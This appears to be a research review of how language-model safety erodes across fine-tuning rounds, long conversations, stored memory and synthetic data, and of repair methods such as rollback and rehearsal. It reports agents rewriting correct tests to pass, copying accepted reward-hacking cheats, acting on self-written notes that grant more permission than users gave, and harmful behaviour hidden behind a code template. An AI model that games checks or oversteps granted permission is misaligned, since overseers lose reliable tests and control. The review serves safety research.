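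A model's average score can rise while the range of problems it can solve shrinks. This is a particular concern in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. It solves about 30 on the first attempt and about 97 if it gets ten attempts at each. After training, it always solves 50 of the problems and never solves the rest. Its first-attempt score has risen from about 30 to 50, but its ten-attempt score has fallen from about 97 to 50.

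*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning overwrites a model's existing abilities, even when the set of training problems stays the same. The problems the model can learn from change as it trains, because it learns nothing from those it always or never solves. Training on the same successful attempts caused more forgetting when they were in their original order than when they were shuffled. Mixing earlier examples back into the training reduced the forgetting and kept first-attempt scores as good or better, so the lost abilities were damage rather than a necessary tradeoff for those scores.

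A model can also lose rare cases when it trains on text that another model wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought wide attention to this problem, which it called model collapse. Simple sampling suggests why rare cases would disappear first. Suppose one example in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, and each new model learns from 1,000 examples written by the previous one. The chance that the disease is missing from the first set is about 37%. Once it is missing, no later model can learn about it. After five generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 73%. A topic that fills half of the examples would still be near its original share, so a test made up of common topics would show almost no decline.

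Keeping the original data prevents this loss, because the rare disease stays in every training set. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models did not collapse when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data instead of replacing it. *Position* (2025) points out that this works even though the real share of the data keeps shrinking towards zero. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concludes that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share approaches zero.

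Much of this disagreement is about what counts as collapse. The first two papers examine whether the error grows without limit over the generations. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data, and treats a lasting gap between them as collapse. Both results can be true. Keeping the real data would then stop the error from growing without limit, but it wouldn't make synthetic text as good as real text.

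Model collapse wears down the data as much as the weights, since each generation can be a new model trained from scratch. But *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the same loop can occur when developers repeatedly fine-tune one model on generated text, which is closer to a series of updates. Even then, the lost abilities are ones the tests don't cover. Asking the model about the rare disease would reveal the loss as soon as it happened, without further stress on the model.

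### Do internal measurements give an earlier warning?

A measurement of a model's weights or internal activity would be valuable if it changed reliably before behaviour did. For loss of plasticity, the usual candidates have not been reliable. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked the average size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units and the behaviour of the attention heads, which select which earlier words to use. In the model with 53 million weights, the average size grew during the first seven rounds, while learning was still improving. In the model with 106 million weights, it shrank for 12 rounds after learning had begun to decline. An unusual pattern in the attention heads appeared before the decline in one model and after it in another.

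Results for safety are more promising. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on harmful responses and used the overall change in its weights as a "danger direction". Moving the original model's weights in that direction made it less safe, as expected. They then fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions and measured how far the weights moved in the same direction.

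With Qwen3-8B, the drift rose quickly from 0 to 6.0 while the safety score, an automated rating of the model's responses, fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The drift then slowed, but the score collapsed to below 1.0. Five of the six combinations of model and dataset showed these two phases. Latent damage would produce this pattern, but other changes in the weights, outside the danger direction, could also have caused the collapse.

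The pattern also differs from the one behind the fourth-power law, where the collapse comes late because movement towards harm speeds up. In these runs the movement slowed down, and the collapse seems to have come late because the models could tolerate a certain amount of drift but not much more. This is a reason to doubt that the law explains real collapses, though it doesn't refute the law, since the danger direction need not be one of the theory's sensitive directions.

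The drift measure has two weaknesses as a warning system. First, the safety score had already dropped by a point before the collapse, so a developer comparing it with the original model's score might have noticed the damage without measuring drift. Second, developers would have to set a warning threshold in advance. When Wang and colleagues varied the training data from 3,000 to 50,000 examples, the final drift ranged only from about 8 to 12, but the safety score ranged from 3.8 to −0.3. The difference in drift between a mild loss and a severe one was small, and it may vary between models.

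A model's internal activity may also give warning of damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* cites research that uses this activity to trace harmful behaviour after fine-tuning to shifts in the model's "persona". According to the paper, the method needs a set of behavioural tests to identify which personas are harmful. The method could therefore miss harms that nobody has thought to test for.

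Wang and colleagues predicted harm before training more successfully. They scored each example in an ordinary instruction dataset by how strongly it would push the weights in the danger direction instead of the safe one, then trained separate models on sets of 1,000 examples ranked from riskiest to safest. Qwen3-8B complied with 71% of harmful requests after training on the riskiest set and under 3% after training on the safest. In 10 of 12 comparisons, harmful compliance fell at every step from the riskiest set to the safest. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B also ranked the sets correctly for a version with 32 billion weights.

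A developer could use such scores to remove risky examples before an update, but the scores depend on the state of the model used to calculate them. When Wang and colleagues started from a state that was less sensitive to the danger direction, the set ranked as riskiest produced 38% compliance instead of 71%. Since sensitivity changes as a model drifts, scores calculated for the first update may not identify the most dangerous examples for the twentieth.

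## Can repeated exposure harm a model whose weights do not change?

Answering a prompt does not change a model's weights. If a million people each open a new conversation and send the model something hostile, the next user gets the same model as the first. Use alone therefore causes no wear, so the comparison with repetitive strain injury fails on this point.

Past exposures can still affect a model's later behaviour within the same conversation, through stored or shared notes, or through training on users' conversations. But in most experiments so far, the first exposure or first few caused most of the harm, which makes it more like an injury from an accident than a repetitive strain injury.

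### Many attempts without any damage

An attacker who keeps trying may eventually succeed against a model that has not weakened at all. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model nearly always refuses may occasionally get through. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, the chance is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000.

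If each attempt to attack a model has a one in a thousand chance of success, the next attempt still has that chance after 999 failures. A tendon that has survived most of its fatigue life, by contrast, is close to tearing. Because a success after many attempts can look like damage from repeated stress, a developer can tell the two apart by running the same safety test in new conversations before and after the attack. If the attacker simply had many tries, the score won't change. Attackers who learn from their failures do raise their chance of success, but without changing the model.

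### Long conversations

Earlier messages in a conversation can affect later replies. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many more messages give an answer that breaches its safeguards. OpenAI gave no failure rates. "Degrade" is a loose word here, since the training is intact and a new conversation starts afresh.

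*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports such a decline in three open models. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pressing for one of two kinds of harmful answer, and an automated classifier labelled every reply as safe or unsafe. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the 51st. If the attempts were independent, the share would have stayed the same throughout.

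In all six combinations of model and request, at least two-thirds of the total decline had occurred by the sixth reply. A falling average doesn't prove that each conversation gradually weakened the model's resistance. Suppose a model has an 11% chance of starting to comply at each turn, and always complies from then on. Half of the conversations would still be safe after six replies, even though the model's resistance had not weakened before it first complied. The real conversations must be more complicated, because under this rule almost none would still be safe at the 51st reply.

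Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the context and make further ones more likely. In support, they found that replies became less safe even as the simulated user's messages became milder. But the classifier may have missed harmful requests that were mildly worded.

Other researchers have measured drift inside the model. Developers train chat models to act as helpful assistants, but the models can also play other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models as they played up to 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They used the difference between the average activity in the assistant role and in the other roles as a scale for how assistant-like a reply is. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing tasks barely moved the models along this scale, but conversations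 about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved them far from the assistant end. In a separate test on one model, replies further from that end tended to precede more harmful answers on the next turn.

This drift differed from wear. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. A practical question would therefore probably bring a drifting model back, whereas lifting one light box would not heal a strained wrist. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly because it partly shapes the latest message. Drift can also appear quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

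Some drift levels off. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had three open models play customers with fixed goals, such as changing a flight, and compared their predictions at every turn with those of GPT-4.1. The gap fluctuated around a steady level. To estimate that level, they fitted the equation

D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

where D(t) is the gap at turn t. If a is 10 and b is −0.5, a gap of 4 grows by 8 and a gap of 30 shrinks by 5, so the gap settles at 20. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated level was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers reminded the model of its goal twice along the way.

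A negative b is weak evidence by itself because random variation also produces one. An unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. The conversations were also short, and keeping to a customer's goal is different from staying safe.

Whether an effect levels off can also depend on what researchers measure. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Their choices of action changed in 40.6% and 40.0% of cases, respectively, so a test of stated positions would have missed much of the change in Claude. In another version, where one model tried to persuade the other, stated positions changed early, while choices of action kept shifting as the conversation grew longer.

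A safeguard can also fail in a long conversation without drift if the model does not consider small signs together. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three mental health support workers on nine scenarios. In each, a user gives five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse during an everyday conversation. No single hint amounts to a crisis, but together they are cause for concern.

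When all five hints came in one message at turn 21, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 replied as the support workers thought they should in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the user spread the same hints over the conversation, these models did so in only 3% to 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did better, with 68% to 97% for hints in one message and 59% to 87% for scattered ones. Both versions of the conversation were equally long, so length alone can't explain the gap, though hints in the latest message may be easier to act on than hints from many turns ago. The failure resembles that of an assessor who passes each task in a shift without considering their combined strain, and it occurs without anything in the model weakening.

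OpenAI has worked on both problems since its 2025 warning. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), also from OpenAI, described new training and short-lived notes about earlier warning signs. It reported that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, but did not give the starting rate, so the number of remaining failures is unclear. GPT-5.5's poor results in the study by Peart and colleagues don't contradict these figures, because OpenAI concentrated on acute danger and the hints in that study did not go that far.

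### Notes that outlast the conversation

Closing a conversation clears the context but not stored memory, which can cause failures in later conversations. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models and found a median failure rate of 53% when checking whether remembered details leaked into unrelated subjects, and over 90% when checking whether memory made a model too agreeable. These rates don't show whether the harm increases as the memory grows.

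Growth in harm from memory is hard to measure in ordinary use, because the work changes too. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, ran an assistant on an Enron employee's emails from the period before the company collapsed. Unsafe replies increased with or without memory as the emails became more sensitive. To separate the effect of memory, the researchers copied the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. They counted a reply only if it was unsafe with the memory and safe without it.

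The rate usually rose as more was stored in memory. On simulated office work, it reached about 30% to 50% in designs that search widely through old notes, but stayed roughly flat, often at 10% to 20%, in a design that favours recent ones. Shuffling past interactions did not remove the upward trend, so the content of the memory mattered more than its order. The researchers had chosen requests that caused trouble in a pilot run, so rates in ordinary use would be lower.

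Stored notes that were harmless in their original setting can do harm when an assistant retrieves them in another. In one example, a diabetic patient asks a medical office's assistant about medication, and the assistant retrieves another diabetic patient's records and includes them in its reply. This differs somewhat from repetitive strain because a single note is enough to do the harm, though a larger store is more likely to contain one.

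A second experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues more closely resembles strain. They gave coding agents a memory containing up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes on unrelated work and a risky note that, if followed, would expose passwords or similar secrets. The risky note stayed the same, but in all seven combinations of model and software, the agents exposed secrets more often as the routine notes accumulated. GPT-5.4's rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, though with only 20 test tasks, these rates reflect few cases. The routine notes seem to have had a combined effect, but the researchers did not report testing whether a few of them were responsible. Unlike a worn tendon, the agent recovers as soon as someone deletes its memory.

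A single session can also do a lot of harm. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave agents minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and had the user tell them to stop asking for confirmation. The agents wrote notes for themselves, which the researchers loaded into new sessions with much more serious tasks, such as changing a payment. In those sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without the notes, each model did so in under 1% of cases. Much of the problem arose when the agents wrote the notes, 93% of which gave broader permission than the user had.

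Another of their experiments varied the number of sessions. Agents updated outdated software tests, which was the correct repair, and kept notes on how they did it. In new sessions, they worked on software in which a correct test had caught a real defect. In 3% of cases without notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the defect. That rose to 54% with notes from one session and 82% with notes from ten, so the first session caused nearly two-thirds of the increase. The effect also differed greatly between models. On a separate test of cheating, notes from ten sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

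*MemEvoBench* (2026) attributes harm from an evolving memory to "cumulative biases", but the harm can also begin abruptly. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a simulated customer-service agent after every ten interactions. Its behaviour was stable until about the 60th interaction, then suddenly became unsafe. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it came to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings.

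This evidence is weak because it comes from one run with ten test requests. Shao and colleagues also did not report giving the refund episode alone to a fresh agent, which would show whether the earlier interactions contributed to the result. In their other memory experiment, a coding agent's refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after three rounds of storing strategies from ordinary programming work. They measured the rate only before and after, so we can't tell whether the decline was gradual.

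### One accepted cheat

Several agents can also share a memory. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all using models with fixed weights. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

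In teams, agents could open a file that showed their teammates' code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. When the file contained a cheat that the check had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then varied the number of accepted cheats in the file to test whether more exposures led to more cheating. The table shows the share of agents that cheated.

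| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The first cheat accounts for at least four-fifths of the total rise in each model, so the rise comes mostly from a single exposure. Luna cheated 44% of the time even with no cheat in view, probably because a sentence in the instructions said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence.

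Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated. Agents may take the file as permission, but they also see in it a method that works. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

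The effect was much weaker outside the original conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

A group can decline gradually even if each member changes suddenly. Vaid placed one cheating agent in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, when honest agents posted no warnings, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The rise probably came from sudden changes that spread from agent to agent, since 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Anyone who watched only the total would see a slow decline. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

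### Conversations as training data

If a developer trains the next version on users' conversations, small effects of repeated exposure can build up in the weights. Chat services often ask users to rate a reply or choose between two. Training on this feedback makes the kinds of reply that users prefer more likely.

Suppose users choose the more flattering of two answers 55% of the time. Each choice is close to a coin toss, and someone who read a few dozen would not notice a pattern. In a standard model of this training, the odds of the flattering answer increase by a factor of

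e^(r/β)

where r measures the users' preference, here the natural logarithm of 55/45, or 0.2, and β sets how strongly training holds the new version to its starting point. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 7.4. A model that gave the flattering answer half the time would then give it 88% of the time. If the developer repeats the process on the new version and users' preferences stay the same, the share rises to 98%. If the second round starts from the original model instead, the share stays at 88%.

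OpenAI concluded that user ratings had probably helped to make a 2025 update of GPT-4o too flattering, though developers combine ratings with other signals that can limit this tendency. An attacker could also use such feedback to poison a model gradually, with misleading data in which each piece looks harmless.

Shao and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a slow build-up, using models that train themselves on coding problems they write, without user ratings. They trained two models with 7 billion weights each for 200 steps and measured safety every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downward through the run, and the researchers report that such declines occur even when the training data contains nothing openly harmful. This is much more like strain than the refund case is, although the published curves are smoothed and could hide sudden drops. The training rewarded correct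 code, so the experiment is weak evidence about user feedback, which rewards whatever users like.

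## Can lost behaviour be protected or restored?

A model does not heal with rest as a tendon does, but a developer who has kept an earlier copy can restore it exactly. Developers who want to keep their later updates must either protect safe behaviour during training or retrain it afterwards. Either approach can bring harmful answers close to zero on standard tests. It is less certain that the safe behaviour has fully returned, and in one study of general ability, much of the loss remained after repair.

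### Going back to a saved copy

A saved copy of a model takes little storage. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. The main drawback of rolling back to a copy is losing every useful update made since it was saved.

The developer also needs to know which copy was sound. Suppose a model has lost half a point of its safety score at each of twenty updates. Restoring the version after the fourth update limits the loss to two points but discards sixteen updates. Restoring the version after the tenth discards only ten but leaves a loss of five points. The choice is easier if a single update did nearly all the harm, because the developer can find that update in about five tests by checking the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. If the damage is latent, however, the sound and damaged copies have similar scores,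 and only further stress would reveal the difference.

If a developer goes back to a sound copy and repeats the useful updates, they will probably do the same harm again unless the training changes. Removing one update from the middle of a series is also difficult. A developer can detach a LoRA correction, but later corrections trained on top of it may not work properly without it. The developer also has to roll back any stored memory separately.

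### Rehearsal and weight penalties

Rehearsal mixes examples of earlier behaviour, such as refusals, into the new training data. A weight penalty uses no old examples during the new training and instead discourages changes to weights that mattered for the earlier behaviour. The best-known version, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds this term to the error that training tries to reduce:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

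θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* its value after safety training, Fᵢ its estimated importance for safety, and λ the strength of the penalty. Changing a weight of importance 100 by 0.01 adds the same penalty as changing a weight of importance 1 by 0.1.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025). They first gave LLaMA2-7B safety training on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that sounded harmful. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, film reviews or code. The table shows harmful compliance, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the share of coding problems the model solved after fine-tuning on code.

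| Method | Harmful compliance after mathematics | After film reviews | After code | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Rehearsal (DER) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Activity matching (LwF) | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 18.9% |

DER stores some safety examples together with the scores the safety-trained model gave each possible next token, and trains the model to keep those scores. LwF keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to that of the safety-trained model, without storing any examples.

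Rehearsal prevented nearly all the harm and lowered scores on the new tasks by one to three points. EWC did much worse on both counts. One likely reason is that it treats each weight separately. Suppose safe behaviour depends on the sum of two equally important weights. Raising both weights changes the behaviour. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount does not, but EWC penalises the two changes equally. It can therefore block harmless learning and still fail to prevent harmful changes.

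Rehearsal also worked when a tenth of the new examples were harmful. Ordinary fine-tuning on this mixture produced harmful compliance rates of 77% to 87%, compared with 2% to 6% for DER. In the mathematics run, cutting DER's safety examples from 250 to 50 raised the rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. A-GEM, which removes the part of an update that conflicts with stored safety examples, did well on harmless data but reached almost 17% on this mixture. LwF seemed to work with 10% harmful data, but its rate rose to 56% at 20%. LwF's three rates for 10% harmful data are identical to those for harmless data, so one set may be a copying error and the rise may be less abrupt than it looks.

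After fine-tuning on the partly harmful data, models trained with the rehearsal method DER refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Tests that use only harmful requests would miss this drawback. The comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so rehearsal may have preserved existing caution or added to it.

These experiments cover one fine-tuning stage after safety training. They don't show whether the small remaining loss would grow over twenty updates.

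### Choosing less harmful examples

A developer can also leave out the training examples that do the most damage. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) choose examples by the size of their gradients, which measures how strongly each would change the weights. From each batch, their method discards examples on which the model's error is unusually high or low. It then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradient sizes are closest to the median, and needs no safety examples.

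A preliminary test compared ways of choosing 3,000 of 15,000 ordinary instructions for fine-tuning. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 2.1% of harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with 18.4% when trained on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% when trained on a random selection and 5.8% when trained on examples with gradients near the median. The ranking was the same for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The sets were all the same size, so size can't explain the difference. Examples with large gradients had answers of about 12 tokens on average, compared with 55 for those near the median. Chat models tend to give long answers, so training one to give a very short answer requires a large change.

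Bach and colleagues then trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The table gives harmful compliance averaged over the four stages and three random seeds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random selection | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
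| Separate directions for each task (O-LoRA) | 16.5% | 23.3% | 6.8% |
| Gradient selection | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Gradient selection had the lowest rate on every model, and average task performance was about as good as with ordinary fine-tuning, or better. Training took about 50% longer. Random selection achieved nearly half the improvement on LLaMA and Qwen3, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on less data.

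Limiting the size of each training step, the closest equivalent to a weight limit for lifting, helped much less. It lowered the rate only to 31.2% on Qwen2.5. The model still learns from the same harmful examples, but in smaller steps.

The rates are averages over the four stages, so they don't show whether harm kept growing or levelled off. They also depend heavily on the order of the tasks. In two other orders, gradient selection kept LLaMA's harmful compliance at about 1%. Bach and colleagues write that EWC made LLaMA less safe, which was true on a second set of harmful requests (31.0% compared with 27.8%) but not on the set in the table.

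### Abilities that return after little training

Sometimes a model that seems to have lost an ability recovers it after very little training. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples in which it took on the identity of an absolutely obedient assistant. Its rate of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99%. Ten examples could hardly have taught the model everything its original safety training did, so most of what it had learned must have survived.

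A second experiment tested this more strictly. Zheng and colleagues taught a new model facts about 100,000 invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on 20,000 other invented people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were lost, they retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. A copy taken after those 150 steps scored nearly 100% on the test, and one taken at the end of training scored 96%. The model could not have learned those answers during the retraining, so it must have kept them. Zheng and colleagues call this apparent loss spurious forgetting.

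The same experiment compared ways of preventing the drop. By the end of ordinary training, accuracy on the old questions was 11%. EWC raised it to 13%, and subtracting part of the weight changes from the new training raised it to 23%. Leaving the model's lowest layers unchanged gave 44%, and rehearsal with a fifth of the old data gave 77%.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can disappear and return. In their simplified model, an input vector k represents the subject of each fact:

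k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The part μ is common to all facts, e is specific to one fact, and α sets how much the facts share. Because the specific parts are almost at right angles, the overlap between any two facts is about α. Training on a new fact therefore shifts every old one by an amount proportional to α. If the new answers are of a similar kind, the shifts point the same way and push the model towards those answers, even on questions about old facts.

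The shift can reverse because the network keeps its internal signals at a fixed overall size. A large common part leaves little room for what distinguishes one fact from another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, training shrinks the common part again, and the old facts reappear without rehearsal. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause a slow, lasting loss.

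Palit and colleagues found this sequence of collapse, recovery and slow erosion in OLMo 2 1B when they taught it facts about invented people. When they taught it facts about real products instead, the old facts didn't return by themselves. Removing the strongest direction from the change to each weight matrix brought most of them back, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. This partial rollback also removed some of the new facts.

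The slow erosion resembles repetitive strain much more than the collapse does. A developer who looked only at the score would notice the collapse first, although it is the part that can be reversed. But the experiments concern facts, and refusals may behave differently.

### Damage that outlasts repair

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) report damage that was harder to undo. They continued pre-training four models on Twitter (now X) posts. The "junk" posts were short and very popular, while the control posts were long and had no likes, replies or shares. Each training mixture contained about 1.2 million tokens, and every model was then trained in the same way to follow instructions. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. Higher numbers are better in the first two rows and worse in the third.

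| | No posts | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with step-by-step reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Understanding long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Risk score on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

More junk generally did more harm, but not in proportion. A model trained on a mixture with 20% junk did almost no worse than one trained on the control posts. The risk score jumped between 20% and 50% junk, then levelled off. The dose was the share of junk in a single training run, so the experiment doesn't show that separate small doses add up.

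Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the model trained only on junk. They trained it on up to 50,000 general instruction examples, which contained nearly five times as many tokens as the junk, and separately tried more pre-training on ordinary web text. At best, the model remained 17.3 points worse than the original on science questions, down from about 20 in the table; 9 points worse on long texts, down from about 23; and 17.4 points worse on risk, down from about 27.

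Training on the control posts also lowered the first two scores by four to five points and raised the risk score by nearly seven, so junk does not account for all of the remaining gap. A fairer comparison would be between the repaired model and a control model given the same extra instruction training.

Zheng and Xing used very different repair data. Zheng's matched the lost behaviour, with refusals for a model that had stopped refusing and, for one that had stopped answering a type of question, more questions of that type. Xing and colleagues chose general data unlike their tests because they wanted to know whether the abilities would return broadly. These general instructions may have failed to bring back reasoning that the model could still do. In most of its wrong answers on the science questions, the junk-trained model had skipped the reasoning altogether. After six rounds of criticism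 from a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, it skipped steps about as rarely as the original model, though GPT-4o-mini may have supplied some of the reasoning itself.

The type of damage may also have differed. A few examples of a new identity could hide refusals through one shift that affects them all, while more than a million tokens of posts could alter many abilities separately. Researchers could check this by training the damaged model on worked solutions in one area of science and testing it in another. A quick recovery there would suggest that the junk had hidden the ability to reason, not destroyed it.

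### Does a restored score mean restored behaviour?

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) repaired models by training them on a single refusal to answer a question about bypassing security checks. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 95.5% of harmful requests. Ten training passes on the refusal reduced this to zero. The example did not appear in the tests, so the model hadn't just memorised the right responses. Zhang and colleagues found that different refusals push the weights in very similar directions, which helps explain why one can replace many. But the choice of refusal still mattered, as one about malware left harmful compliance at 16.4% in a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

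A repair can also push a score past its original value. Mistral-7B complied with 23.6% of harmful requests before the harmful training and 16.4% after the repair, so the repair did not return it to its original state. The model may have become safer, or just more likely to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. It kept its skill at ordinary tasks such as mathematics, but these contain few borderline requests and so would reveal little about excessive refusals. The main experiments did not test for such refusals, which rehearsal appeared to cause in the study by Alssum and colleagues.

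Harmful behaviour can also survive in situations the test does not cover. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, a kind of training that also makes models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations, and harmful answers to the usual test questions almost disappeared. When the researchers asked the same questions and required answers in a code template, the rate was about ten times higher but still low, at 0.41%. The second round of training had removed most of the harmful answers in this format too.

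Mixing the two kinds of data from the start hid much more. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code and the rest ordinary conversations, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to under 0.4% of the usual questions but 22.3% of those with the template. Rehearsal could therefore hide harmful behaviour when the new data contains harmful examples. Alssum and colleagues report good results for such data, but they used standard sets of harmful requests, which might miss behaviour that appears only in settings similar to those of the harmful examples.

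A test of whether a repair worked should use questions the repair data did not cover, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and prompts that resemble the data that caused the damage. To check for latent damage, testers would also need to put the repaired model and the original under the same further stress. A model restored from a saved copy doesn't need this comparison, because its weights are identical to the original's.

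## Why can every update pass while the total loss grows?

A developer can restore a lost behaviour only after noticing the loss, and testing every update may not reveal it. Sometimes each loss is too small to distinguish from chance, or falls within the drop the developer allows. A better reference version, more prompts or a running total can expose a series of these small losses. None of these methods helps if the test measures the wrong behaviour, because the score then stays level however much the model has lost.

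### Five passes and a ten-point loss

When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five domains with their protective method, its safety score fell 1.6 to 2.7 points each time. Suppose a developer rejects any version that scores more than 5% below the reference version. The table applies this rule to the scores above, using either the previous version or the original as the reference.

| After training on | Safety score | Lowest score allowed, previous-version check | Result | Lowest score allowed, fixed-baseline check | Result |
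|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Original) | 91.4 | | | | |
| Medicine | 89.8 | 86.8 | Pass | 86.8 | Pass |
| Law | 87.1 | 85.3 | Pass | 86.8 | Pass |
| Code | 85.2 | 82.7 | Pass | 86.8 | Fail |
| Finance | 83.4 | 80.9 | Pass | 86.8 | Fail |
| Science | 81.6 | 79.2 | Pass | 86.8 | Fail |

Every version passes the previous-version check because the lowest acceptable score falls along with the model's score. In the fixed-baseline check, the limit stays at 86.8, so the model fails from the third update on. The previous-version check doesn't limit the total loss. A model that lost just under 5% at every update would always pass, and after 14 updates it would have about half its original score.

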